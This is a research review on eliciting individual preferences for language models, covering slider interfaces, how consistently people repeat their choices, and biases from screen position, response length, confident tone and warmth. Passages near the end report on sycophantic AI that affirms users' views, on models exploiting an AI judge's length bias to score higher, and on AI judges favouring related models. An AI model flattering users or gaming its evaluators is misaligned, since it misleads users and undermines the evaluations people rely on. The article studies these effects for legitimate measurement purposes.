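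Twelve people used both this tool and a plain chat interface with the same model. They had to reproduce three versions of an email with one interface and three versions of an explanation with the other, and the researchers varied which task went with which interface. Each version had four required qualities, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. A rater who didn't know which interface had produced a text checked it for each quality, and a second rater reviewed the scores. Texts from the tool had an average of 3.61 of the four required qualities, compared with 3.31 for plain chat (p = 0.036).

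This is the only one of the five studies in which someone other than the user judged the output's quality, so it gives the best evidence that such controls can improve a text. The improvement is small, from 83% to 90% of requirements met. The study also did not test whether the tool can identify what a person wants, because participants received the target in advance, whereas a person with no clear idea of the right tone would first have to find it.

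In Mallavarapu and Gu's study, 16 people used *DimSteer* and plain prompting to revise drafts toward their own goals. The drafts were two descriptive texts, two workplace messages and one text of their own choice. Both conditions used the same model and let people compare versions. With *DimSteer*, participants had to rely on the sliders, although the full tool also accepts prompts.

Sliders saved participants a lot of time and effort. Tasks took an average of 3.22 minutes with sliders and 5.72 with prompts, and every participant was faster with sliders. Participants made slightly more revisions with sliders, a median of 4.5 per task compared with 3.5, so each revision took about 43 seconds instead of 98. With sliders, median ratings on a seven-point scale fell from 6 to 2 for effort and from 5 to 2 for frustration. But participants felt equally successful with both, giving a median rating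 of 6. Nobody rated the finished texts independently, so we don't know whether the faster drafts were as good.

The two tools also differ in where the attributes on their sliders come from. Zhang and colleagues take them from the user's prompt, though their program can suggest more. *DimSteer* finds them in the model's drafts. All 16 participants agreed that they had wanted to adjust the attributes *DimSteer* offered, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

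If that is right, a system that waits for people to state their preferences will miss many of them. But participants answered these questions after using the sliders, and it is hard to remember what one would have thought of beforehand. Mallavarapu and Gu could have measured this better, because their participants wrote down the changes they intended before seeing any sliders. The paper reports only examples from these notes, and they are mixed. One person who wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" recognised this as the "Directness" slider, which only named an existing wish more clearly. Another wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable and hadn't known how to describe this until a slider called "Dissonance" appeared.

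In the second case, the slider may have revealed a preference or helped to create one. The difference matters little to someone finishing a single description of a storm, but becomes important if the system stores the slider's final position and makes the next storm description equally dissonant.

It is also unclear how much *DimSteer*'s method of finding attributes contributes. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared its lists of attributes with lists suggested by a chat model. They preferred *DimSteer*'s list in 21 of 32 comparisons, but called 81% of its attributes useful, compared with 84% of the chat model's. They saw only the labels, so the test doesn't show which sliders would work better.

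### When the next position is not the next level

A slider suggests that its positions are in order. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested this assumption with a five-level slider that controls the complexity of scientific answers. They made the five levels by asking GPT-5 mini to write for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Sixteen people, mostly with a scientific background, explored unfamiliar topics for 15 minutes with the slider and 15 minutes with ordinary chat.

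Thirteen of the 16 people valued being able to change the complexity. This finding comes from interviews that one researcher mostly coded alone, and the study didn't measure how much people learned. Their behaviour gives some independent support, since seven people described the level they wanted in their prompts to the ordinary chat. Four of those seven hadn't yet seen the slider, so it hadn't prompted their wish to adjust complexity.

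The main complaint, from ten participants, was that the levels should be more distinct, and six said that some neighbouring levels felt much the same. The researchers then had several models write five levels for each of 98 scientific questions. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words. GPT-5 mini increased jargon at all four steps between levels for only 13% of questions, compared with the 6% expected from tossing a coin at each step. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, did so for 46%, or 80% when the levels ranged from a child to an expert. All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

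With GPT-5 mini, moving from level 1 to level 2 increased jargon for 88% of questions, but later steps did so for only 57–65%. A user who prefers level 2 to level 1 has therefore probably chosen more technical language, but one who prefers level 4 to level 3 may have chosen less technical language. Because the meaning of a level changes from one question to the next, it would be safer to measure the jargon and length of the response the user settled on, and use those as evidence of their preference, than to store "likes level 4".

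One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study first moved a slider to its maximum to see how far it went. Intermediate positions became meaningful only after that. This is sensible, but it means that a user's first movements are often tests, and a program that learns from every movement would wrongly treat them as preferences.

### Three kinds of success

| Study | Prediction, or match with stated preference | Result | Control or ease |
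|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Closer match with slider and calibration than with prompting | No significant difference in satisfaction | No significant difference in perceived control |
| Wilde and colleagues | Slider answers predicted new answers better than choices | No significant difference in liking | Choices easier |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not measured | 0.3 more requirements met, out of 4 | More control than with plain chat |
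| Mallavarapu and Gu | Not measured | No difference in self-rated success | Less effort, but opinion divided on control |
| Panigrahi and August | Not measured | Not measured | Most valued the flexibility |

No study found a clear gain in all three columns, although only two measured all three. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others, because each depends on something different. Prediction improves when answers carry more information about the person. The result improves only if that information would change what the system produces, which was rarely the case for the robot. A feeling of control depends on whether people can make the changes they care about, even if the system learns nothing from those changes.

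The studies also had different results on how much control people felt. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated their control at 6.25 out of 7 with the new tool and 4.08 with plain chat. In the *DimSteer* study, nine of the 16 participants felt more in control with sliders and seven with prompts, although 14 said that sliders took less effort. Half would rather use sliders for their own writing, and half prompts. Those who preferred prompts liked being free to explain exactly what they wanted.

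One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues let people turn any phrase into a control and still edit the prompt, while Mallavarapu and Gu limited them mostly to the sliders that the program offered. Bo and colleagues provided one slider, on a dimension they chose themselves, and found no significant gain in control. If this explanation is right, being able to decide what to adjust matters more than having a slider. But it relies on comparing small studies with different tasks. Zhang and colleagues' tool also highlighted the words that each control had affected and kept a map of earlier versions, and either feature could have made people feel more in control.

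People also used different controls for different purposes. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study made 277 sliders and adjusted each more than twice on average, for a total of 659 adjustments. They adjusted the other 253 controls only 110 times. They mostly used sliders to find the right degree of a tone, and switches to choose whether to include certain content. Eight of the 12 participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls was extra work.

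Bo and colleagues' participants also disagreed about how much a system should do for them. Some liked setting the slider themselves, and others preferred to talk and let the program work out their preferences. One person compared calibration to an eye test, in which a series of simple comparisons leads to the right prescription. Another found it "judgy" when the inference version displayed its estimate of their taste. A product that offers only one of these methods will probably suit only some of its users.

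The clearest difference in ratings in Bo and colleagues' study was that participants expected all three adaptive versions to remember their preferences in the future significantly better than the prompting version. Nobody returned for a second session, so this was only an impression. It is also uncertain whether participants would have wanted the same settings again. One participant thought people could suddenly change their minds within a conversation, and another hesitated to let a chatbot remember preferences that might change over time.

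## Asking the same person twice, or in two ways

Suppose the student who picked the wedge explanation on Monday sees the same two answers on Thursday and picks the proof. A Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights can only treat one of the two choices as a mistake. But the change has four possible causes, and each calls for a different response from the system.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

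| Reason | What happened to the student | What more questions would show | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Clicked carelessly on one of the days | Answers vary as much within an hour as over a week | Average over many answers |
| Change of taste | Came to like proofs after a few days of practice | Answers agree within a day but drift apart over time | Give old answers less weight |
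| Different context | Was learning on Monday and revising for an exam on Thursday | The old answer returns when the old situation does | Estimate how the situation affects the preference |
| Preference formed by the question | Had no view on proofs until the program asked | The answer depends on the wording or format | Ask in more than one way |

One repeat isn't enough to tell these reasons apart. A student whose tastes never change and who picks the preferred answer 80% of the time would make the same choice in both sessions on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pairs. Another student might pick the preferred answer 90% of the time but have 22% of their preferences reverse between sessions. This student's choices would match on 82% of the other pairs and 18% of the reversed ones, which is also 68% overall.

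Repeating some questions on the same day would show the difference, because the first student would still agree with themselves 68% of the time and the second 82%. But people may remember what they answered an hour ago, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

A system can follow a changing taste by multiplying the influence of all earlier answers by 0.95 each time a new one arrives. However many answers the user gives, the estimate is then only about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted answers. This loss of precision is reasonable if the user's taste is drifting, but if the inconsistencies are random errors, the system is discarding useful data.

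### Preferences that form when someone asks

The idea that people form preferences while answering comes largely from research on gambling. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and, separately, to put a price on each. In a typical pair from this research, one bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

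No pair of rewards can produce both answers, because the choice implies that the safer bet has the higher reward and the prices imply the opposite. Random error is a poor explanation too. It should produce reversals in both directions, but people who choose the riskier bet rarely put a higher price on the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, but give the odds more weight when they choose.

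The two psychologists later argued more generally that people often construct a preference when they need one. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) apply this argument to AI in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They object that methods for learning individual rewards assume users have direct access to their preferences in unfamiliar situations.

For language models, the argument applies more strongly to rating sliders than to difference sliders. Scoring one response at a time resembles pricing one bet at a time, so two separate ratings can contradict a choice between the same responses. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers were less likely to contradict themselves in this way because they saw both responses together and priced the improvement from one to the other. The amounts they gave may still have depended on which differences the question made them notice.

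Some preferences are probably stable, however. The bets were almost equal in value, so the format of the question could change the answer. If the riskier bet had paid $400, hardly anyone would have chosen the safer one. The consumer researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on how they are asked, although people may discover these preferences only when they experience a product.

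Both views can be right about the same user. A person may have no opinion about "formality" in the abstract but dislike every stiff response they read. This would fit the finding in PRISM that the qualities people called important in advance correlated only weakly with the ones they said had mattered after a conversation.

### The same pairs three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* directly tests whether people's choices are consistent. Ten of the participants who had compared answers with and without their personal memories judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted how often a participant preferred the same answer both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

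| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% interval for the overall figure would be 57% to 77%. But each person contributed seven or eight repeats on average, and some people are probably more consistent than others. Even a correlation of 0.1 between one person's repeats would widen the interval to about 54% to 80%. The ten people who returned may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

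The Bradley-Terry model predicts that strong preferences repeat more often than slight ones, which makes sense. These numbers are weak evidence for that, because the 15-point difference has an interval from about −7 to 37, even before allowing for clustering.

The test also can't show which of the four reasons applied. The participant's situation may have changed even though the text on the screen was identical. Someone who asked how to prepare for a presentation the next day may judge the answers differently once the presentation is over.

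People seem more consistent over shorter intervals, at least when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a five-point scale to rate how similar pairs of responses were overall, in form and in meaning. Each person rated three pairs again later in the session, after at least 12 other items and with the two responses in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

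When participants rated the same pair again, their rating never changed by more than one point, whereas two different people's ratings were within one point of each other in only 78–84% of cases. Each participant therefore appears to have had their own way of judging, which lasted for the session. This is encouraging for personalisation, but similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than taste, and some participants may have recognised the pairs.

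### How well could any system predict these answers?

People's inconsistency limits how accurate any system can be, and the repeat test lets us estimate that limit. We assume that the person's tastes stay the same, their errors in the two sessions are independent, and they always pick one side. For each pair, p is the probability of the answer the person gives more often, so p lies between 0.5 and 1.

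Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible system always predicts the more frequent answer and is right with probability p. If we write q = 2p − 1, so that q is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for complete certainty, then over all pairs

agreement = (1 + average of q²) / 2
best accuracy = (1 + average of q) / 2

If agreement is 68%, the average of q² is 0.36. The average of q can't be above the square root of this, 0.6, and it can't be below 0.36, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The best accuracy is therefore between (1 + 0.36)/2 = 68% and (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80%.

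The limit on how accurately a model can predict a person's choices is 80% if the person gives their more frequent answer 80% of the time on every pair. It is 68% if the person is completely certain about 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. The limit for real users is probably between these two figures, since some pairs are close and others aren't.

The same calculation gives an accuracy limit of 74–85% for strong preferences and 59–71% for slight ones. If all pairs within each group were equally difficult, the upper ends of these ranges would correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. The learned weights in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, which the paper describes as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. But agreement between two noisy answers is only the lowest possible value of the limit, so a better system might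 still gain up to 12 percentage points.

Several things could move the limit:

- **Sampling error.** If the true agreement were anywhere in the simple interval of 57% to 77%, the limit could be anywhere from 57% to 87%.
- **Ties.** Participants could answer "about the same" on the repeat, and the count of 51 treats such an answer as a failure to agree. Across the whole study, they gave this answer for 18% of pairs. If 13 of the 24 failures were ties, people who picked a side again picked the same one in 51 of 62 cases, or 82%. The limit for predicting that side would then be 82–90%. A system that also has to predict ties faces a harder task, so this higher range doesn't apply to it.
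- **Memory.** If people remembered some answers and repeated them, they were less consistent than 68% suggests, and the limit is lower.
- **Change of taste.** The student whose preferences partly reversed agrees with Monday's answers only 68% of the time. However, a system with enough answers from Thursday could predict Thursday's choices with 90% accuracy.

The best personal model predicted about 65% of held-out choices in PRISM. If PRISM's participants were as inconsistent as these ten people, even a perfect model would predict only 3 to 15 percentage points more.

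### Ratings against choices

Another way to test consistency is to change the format of the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and choices for the same 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model far weaker than those of 2026. Thirteen online workers rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two responses in each pair, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices. They repeated the procedure on 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

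| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and choices disagreed for 59.4% of the pairs that people judged. (The paper's text gives 58%, but its table lists that figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo.) In three quarters of these disagreements, one format gave a winner and the other a tie. The two formats gave opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs.

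That lower figure is still not reassuring, because when both formats gave a winner, the winners were opposite 34% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that responses had closer ratings in these conflicting pairs than in pairs where the formats agreed, as we would expect if small influences decide close cases.

Different people did the rating and the choosing, so the human figures don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Each result also combines three people's answers. If the researchers rounded the average rating to a whole number, as they did in another part of the paper, some of the ties come from rounding.

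A comparison in the paper suggests that differences between people may explain much of the disagreement between ratings and choices. Bansal and colleagues checked how well one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side was a tie. Scoring ratings against choices the same way gives 40.6% + 45.0%/2 = 63.1%. Agreement was about the same whether both the format and the people changed or only the people did. The format may still matter, because comparing ratings with choices means comparing two combined judgments, which should agree better than one combined judgment and a single person's.

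GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same pairs using both ratings and choices, but its ties partly reflect the procedure. It made each choice twice, with the responses in both orders, and a tie was recorded if its choice changed. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed for 50% of pairs.

Bansal and colleagues also had people rate two responses shown side by side, using the same scale from 1 to 7 as the separate ratings. When converted into choices, these ratings disagreed with the separate ones for 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing the responses together changes what people pay attention to, as with the bets. Some of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, but we can't say how much without a repeat in the same format.

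In one of the paper's examples, workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one and called the other dull. Workers who rated each response separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. The abstract mentions an opposite case, in which density helped in ratings, so the examples don't establish a general rule.

The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model improved the win rate over picking a response at random.

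| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Training on choices looks twice as good when people judge by choosing, but no better when they judge by rating. Wilde and colleagues' slider tests had a similar problem. For one user, it would be safer to test a system in both formats, or to check whether the person keeps using its responses.

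### Stable averages from inconsistent answers

Studies that pool many judgments often report very high reliability, but this doesn't necessarily mean that individual preferences are just as stable. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether an advertisement should go at the start, early on, late or at the end of a model's response. For each of 258 conversations, they compared all six pairs of positions, both with and without a "Sponsored" label.

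The researchers randomly split the conversations into two halves and estimated from each half how much people liked each of the four positions. They repeated this 100 times and correlated the two sets of scores, with a standard correction for using only half the data. Reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with labels and 0.966 without.

Individual answers were much harder to predict. The most accurate model, trained on some of the human judgments, predicted 50.5% correctly with labels and 55.8% without. These figures cover six questions, such as which advertisement was easier to notice, and each answer could be A, B or a tie. They also reflect the model's mistakes, so they don't measure how consistent the annotators were.

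Both results can be true because errors cancel out in an average. Suppose people prefer an advertisement at the end to one at the start 60% of the time. Two independent answers would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. But if each half of the data contains 129 such answers, both halves will have the same majority answer about 98% of the time.

The reliability figures also leave out some sources of disagreement. Ai and colleagues split the data by conversation, so the same 12 annotators contributed to both halves. The test doesn't show whether 12 other people would have the same preferences, or whether any of the original 12 would repeat an answer. With only four positions, a single unpopular one can produce a high correlation, and people disliked advertisements at the start with or without a label.

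A system for one user can also average, but over far fewer answers. If a user picks the briefer response 60% of the time, the majorities in two separate sets of 25 choices will agree only about 74% of the time, compared with 52% for single answers and 98% for the pooled data. The user's estimated weights are therefore more reliable than any one answer, but only if all the answers reflect the same taste.

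### Reflection before answering

If people form preferences while answering, one remedy is to help them think first. Blair and colleagues built a system that does this through conversation. The user sees a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains what is good or bad about each. The system then uses GPT-3.5 to guess which features the user is relying on, suggest others they might have overlooked, and prompt the user to explain why these do or don't matter. Later, GPT-3.5 predicts the user's judgments of new examples from the whole conversation.

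Thirty people tested the system in two studies, and none of them judged text. In one study, 21 people decided whether an agent that gathers apples among other agents' orchards was behaving "respectfully". In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. The baseline chose examples in the same way and also asked for explanations, but left out the reflective conversation.

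| Study | With reflection | Without reflection | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 68% | 59% | 9 points (5 to 13) |
| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 12 points (4 to 27) |

Reflection improved prediction in both studies. It may have helped people explain a view they already had, or the language model's suggestions may have given them a view, which they then applied when they labelled the test examples after the conversation. The interviews support both explanations. Some participants kept the same rules throughout, while several in the apple study said the suggested features had made them revise their idea of respect.

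In Li et al. (2025), *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, users who answered a language model's open-ended questions likewise reported that the model raised considerations they had not anticipated. This is useful if those considerations matter to them. But if the model keeps mentioning the same few, users may become more alike, and the system will look more accurate because it has influenced the answers it predicts.

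Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which reflection led to more stable preferences, but they didn't ask their own participants the same questions again on another day. To find out whether reflection makes preferences last, researchers would need to assign some people to reflect and others not to, then repeat the questions a few weeks later without the conversation. If the people who reflected gave the same answers more often than the others, that would be evidence of a lasting preference, although they might just be remembering the language model's arguments.

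Reflection also takes time that people could spend labelling examples. In the car study, the conversation took an average of 18 minutes, while labelling 30 examples would have taken about seven at the participants' usual pace. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels predicted their other judgments with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the reflective system. In the apple study, the reflective system was more accurate, at 68% compared with 59% for the network. People in that study differed more in what they meant by "respectful", and their rules were often conditional. Such rules may be easier to explain in words than to infer from 30 labels.

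## Errors that the questions and the interface introduce

Asking the same question twice exposes careless clicks but not habits, such as favoring the response on the left. A user with that habit will probably favor the left again next week and look consistent. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because averaging reduces random errors but not the error the habit causes, so the estimate becomes more precise while staying wrong. To find such errors, the designer has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as which response is on the left, and check whether the answers change.

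### A lean toward one side of the screen

Suppose a user doesn't care whether answers are brief or long but tends to click on the left one. We can add this lean to the Bradley-Terry model as an intercept b, a constant that doesn't depend on the responses:

P(left response chosen) = σ(b + w·d)

Here d is the left response's feature scores minus the right one's. If the intercept b is 0.4 and the user values both responses equally, they pick the left one with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%. Now suppose the user doesn't care about length, but the interface always puts the briefer response on the left, and the two responses differ by 1 in brevity. The user picks the briefer response about 60% of the time, so a system without an intercept gives brevity a weight of 0.4. If developers then tune a model against this reward with a penalty strength β of 0.1, the odds of the briefer response rise by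 a factor of exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55.

| Position of the briefer answer | How often the user picks it | Brevity weight without an intercept | Brevity weight with an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 60% | 0.4 | Cannot be determined |
| On the left half the time | 50% | 0 | 0, with a lean of 0.4 |

If the briefer answer is always on the left, an intercept can't separate the user's lean toward the left from a taste for brevity. The choices determine only the sum of the lean and the brevity weight, so a lean of 0.4 with no taste for brevity fits exactly as well as the reverse. Random order separates the two. A user with a lean of 0.4 and no taste for brevity picks the briefer answer 60% of the time when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right, whereas a taste for brevity alone would produce the same percentage on both sides.

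Even when the order of the answers is random, a model without an intercept for position still underestimates real preferences. A user with a brevity weight of 2 and a lean of 0.4 toward the left picks the briefer answer 92% of the time when it is on the left and 83% when it is on the right. The average is 87%, which gives an estimated weight of 1.94. With a lean of 1.5, the estimate would fall to 1.37. Adding the intercept brings the estimate back to 2.

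Neither correction requires extra questions, but both are less reliable in short sessions. If coin tosses decide the sides, the briefer answer appears on the same side at least eight times in 11% of ten-question sessions, so it is better to balance the sides deliberately. The intercept also has to be estimated, and after 24 close choices its typical error is about 0.4, as large as the lean itself. The system should therefore start from a prior based on other users' leans.

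In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had paid annotators compare thousands of pairs of responses, usually with at least three annotators per pair. The second response won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Excluding the undecided pairs, the annotators leaned toward the second response by 0.13 in log-odds. This may not be a bias because, as the researchers point out, stronger models may have written the second response more often.

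Presenting each pair in both orders would show whether a user favours one side. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes giving people 15 pairs of responses to an instruction and the same 15 in reverse order, then counting for each annotator how many pairs showed the bias. The count per person matters for personalisation. If half of all users lean left by 0.4 and half lean right by 0.4, the average lean is zero, but every user's estimated weights can still be wrong.

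People also favour early items in long lists such as search results, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes. This is only weak evidence about how people choose between two responses, because few people read a whole list, while most can read both responses.

### Length and formatting

Users can tell which response is longer more easily than which is better, so they may use length as a shortcut for quality. In the clearest experiment with people, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between pairs of them. The better document was almost always longer, so the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the lengths. They kept the best document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same amount it had been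 shorter. For example, if the best document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new weaker version had about 1,400.

Across 300 matched judgments, the lawyers' preference for the better document fell from 70.3% when it was longer to 43.7% when it was shorter (95% interval for the drop: 11 to 41 points). If only the effect of length changed, being longer added about 0.56 to the log-odds of being chosen, and being better added about 0.30. But the longer rewrite may also have contained more useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't attribute the whole drop to lawyers using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

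Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern among ordinary users of a chat application, who occasionally compared two responses. A response that was 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also preferred responses that had richer formatting and responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful work, but models that think longer may also write better answers.

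The preference for longer responses varies between studies. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covers several languages, reports that people leaned slightly toward longer responses. This lean grew with the difference in length, but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds that the responses people chose were only slightly longer on average. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the responses people preferred and those they rejected, but they had capped responses at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

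The usual correction adds length and formatting to the model as features of their own:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(quality gap + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × formatting difference)

LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the public website Chatbot Arena, used this method to rank models from visitors' votes. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In a later analysis from the same site, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was about eight times the one for headings.

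Length is one of the main things users have preferences about, so a personal system can't subtract its effect the way a leaderboard that compares models' abilities can. The correction would remove a real taste for detail along with the bias toward longer responses. It is safer to measure the preference for length separately, by showing the same content at two lengths, and to keep the lengths equal in all other pairs. This requires extra questions, and also extra computing because models often miss a target length. Yang and colleagues had to regenerate documents until the word count was within 5% of the target. Even then, a user may pick the longer version without reading it because it looks thorough.

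### Confidence, warmth and agreement

A confident tone can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to write either with authority or with caution. Online workers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers did the same for a subset. The workers missed more factual errors in confident responses than in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses.

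Ratings of how assertive a response was also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of its quality. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, because good responses may deserve a confident tone. The models date from 2023, and current models' mistakes may be harder to spot, which would make the problem worse today.

Suppose the student reads a confident answer with a wrong formula next to a hesitant answer with the right one, and picks the first. A system with a feature for directness will raise that feature's weight and write future answers with more certainty than the facts justify. To avoid this, the system can check both answers before learning from the choice, and discard the pair if only one is correct. The checks take time and will sometimes be wrong, and discarding pairs leaves fewer choices to learn from.

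Warmth has a similar effect on votes. Arena, as the voting website is now called, used a language model to sort responses by tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These are ordinary votes rather than an experiment, so the friendlier models may also have been better in other ways. Very negative responses beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, probably because some people had asked the chatbot to insult them. The tone a user prefers can therefore depend on the request.

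Agreement with the user's opinion is harder to separate from quality than tone is. In two experiments, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated responses 9% higher in quality when the AI affirmed their position, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and were no more likely to choose the AI they had tried first.

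Participants who chose the agreeable option were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Users may therefore know that they are choosing comfort over advice, so their choice may partly reflect a real preference, not just measurement error. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two options, so a system that assumed everyone wants agreement would misjudge many people.

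When a response agrees with the user, the system can draw the wrong conclusion about the user's other preferences. Suppose the student writes, "I think a cone fills half of its cylinder." One response warmly agrees, and the other explains that the right fraction is a third. If the student picks the first, a system without a feature for agreement may conclude that they like short, friendly responses. One correction is to generate both responses from a version of the question without the opinion, so that neither can flatter the student. This also removes context that a good answer might need, such as the misunderstanding itself. Another is to use only pairs in which both responses take the same position, but then the system can't learn anything from disagreements.

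### Language model judges have their own biases

Many systems use a language model in place of the user during development, so its biases matter too, and they differ from people's. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), language model judges that saw each pair in both orders picked the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. They kept their verdict after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. The human annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* leaned slightly toward the second response. A correction for position bias learned from the *PRIMEAPE* judges would therefore make estimates worse for people like these annotators.

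Judges can also favour text from related models. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-5 favoured responses by an older GPT-4 model by 11 percentage points, although LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own responses. A simulated user of this kind may appear to prefer a certain writing style when it is only favouring a related model.

Developers can ask a language model judge the same question in both orders as often as they like, because it doesn't retain earlier comparisons. Swapping the order doesn't remove the effect of length, however. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a leaderboard that randomised the order of responses but didn't adjust for their length or style, because people had similar biases. Models could then score higher by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer responses, to a degree that people would probably not have rewarded.

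### How the slider's design changes the answer

Studies of language models rarely vary the design of a rating slider, so most of the evidence on the errors it causes comes from surveys about other subjects. These surveys show which errors to look for, but not how large they are when people rate a chatbot.

A slider's handle has to start at some position, and some people leave it there or don't move it far enough. In web surveys that Mingnan Liu and Frederick Conrad published in 2019, significantly more people gave an answer of 25, 50, 75 or 100 on a 101-point slider when the handle started at that value. The effect was not consistent on sliders with 7 or 21 points.

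If a user always moves the handle 90% of the way from the start to the intended position, the error does little harm. With a start at 50, an intended 90 becomes 86 and an intended 20 becomes 23. The recorded rating is a linear function of the intended one, so estimating the user's offset and spread corrects for the error. An untouched handle is worse, because the system records a rating the user didn't give. Hiding the handle until the user clicks on the line prevents this, but Liu and Conrad found that more people then skipped the question on 101-point sliders.

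The numbers and labels at the ends of a scale also affect answers. In a survey experiment that Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published in 1991, people rated their success in life. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the equivalent values from −5 to 0, apparently because negative numbers suggested failure and not just a lack of success. A control slider from −100 for budget to 100 for luxury may likewise discourage people who want something slightly cheap from choosing a negative value. If the labels stay the same, each user's offset can absorb much of the effect, but the designer has to estimate the offsets again after improving the labels.

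People often round their ratings to convenient numbers such as 50 or 75. Rounding to the nearest 10 adds an error of about 3 points, but if the ratings already have 12 points of noise, the total rises only to 12.3. Rounding matters more for close comparisons, since intended ratings of 76 and 84 both become 80. Hiding the number, as PRISM did, removes round numbers as targets but leaves the slider's labelled ends and middle.

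Clustering near the top of the scale loses more information. In the ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected, people gave about 80% of responses more than 4 out of 7, and many got a 7, although the model was weak even for 2023. Someone who has already given a 7 cannot show that the next response is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

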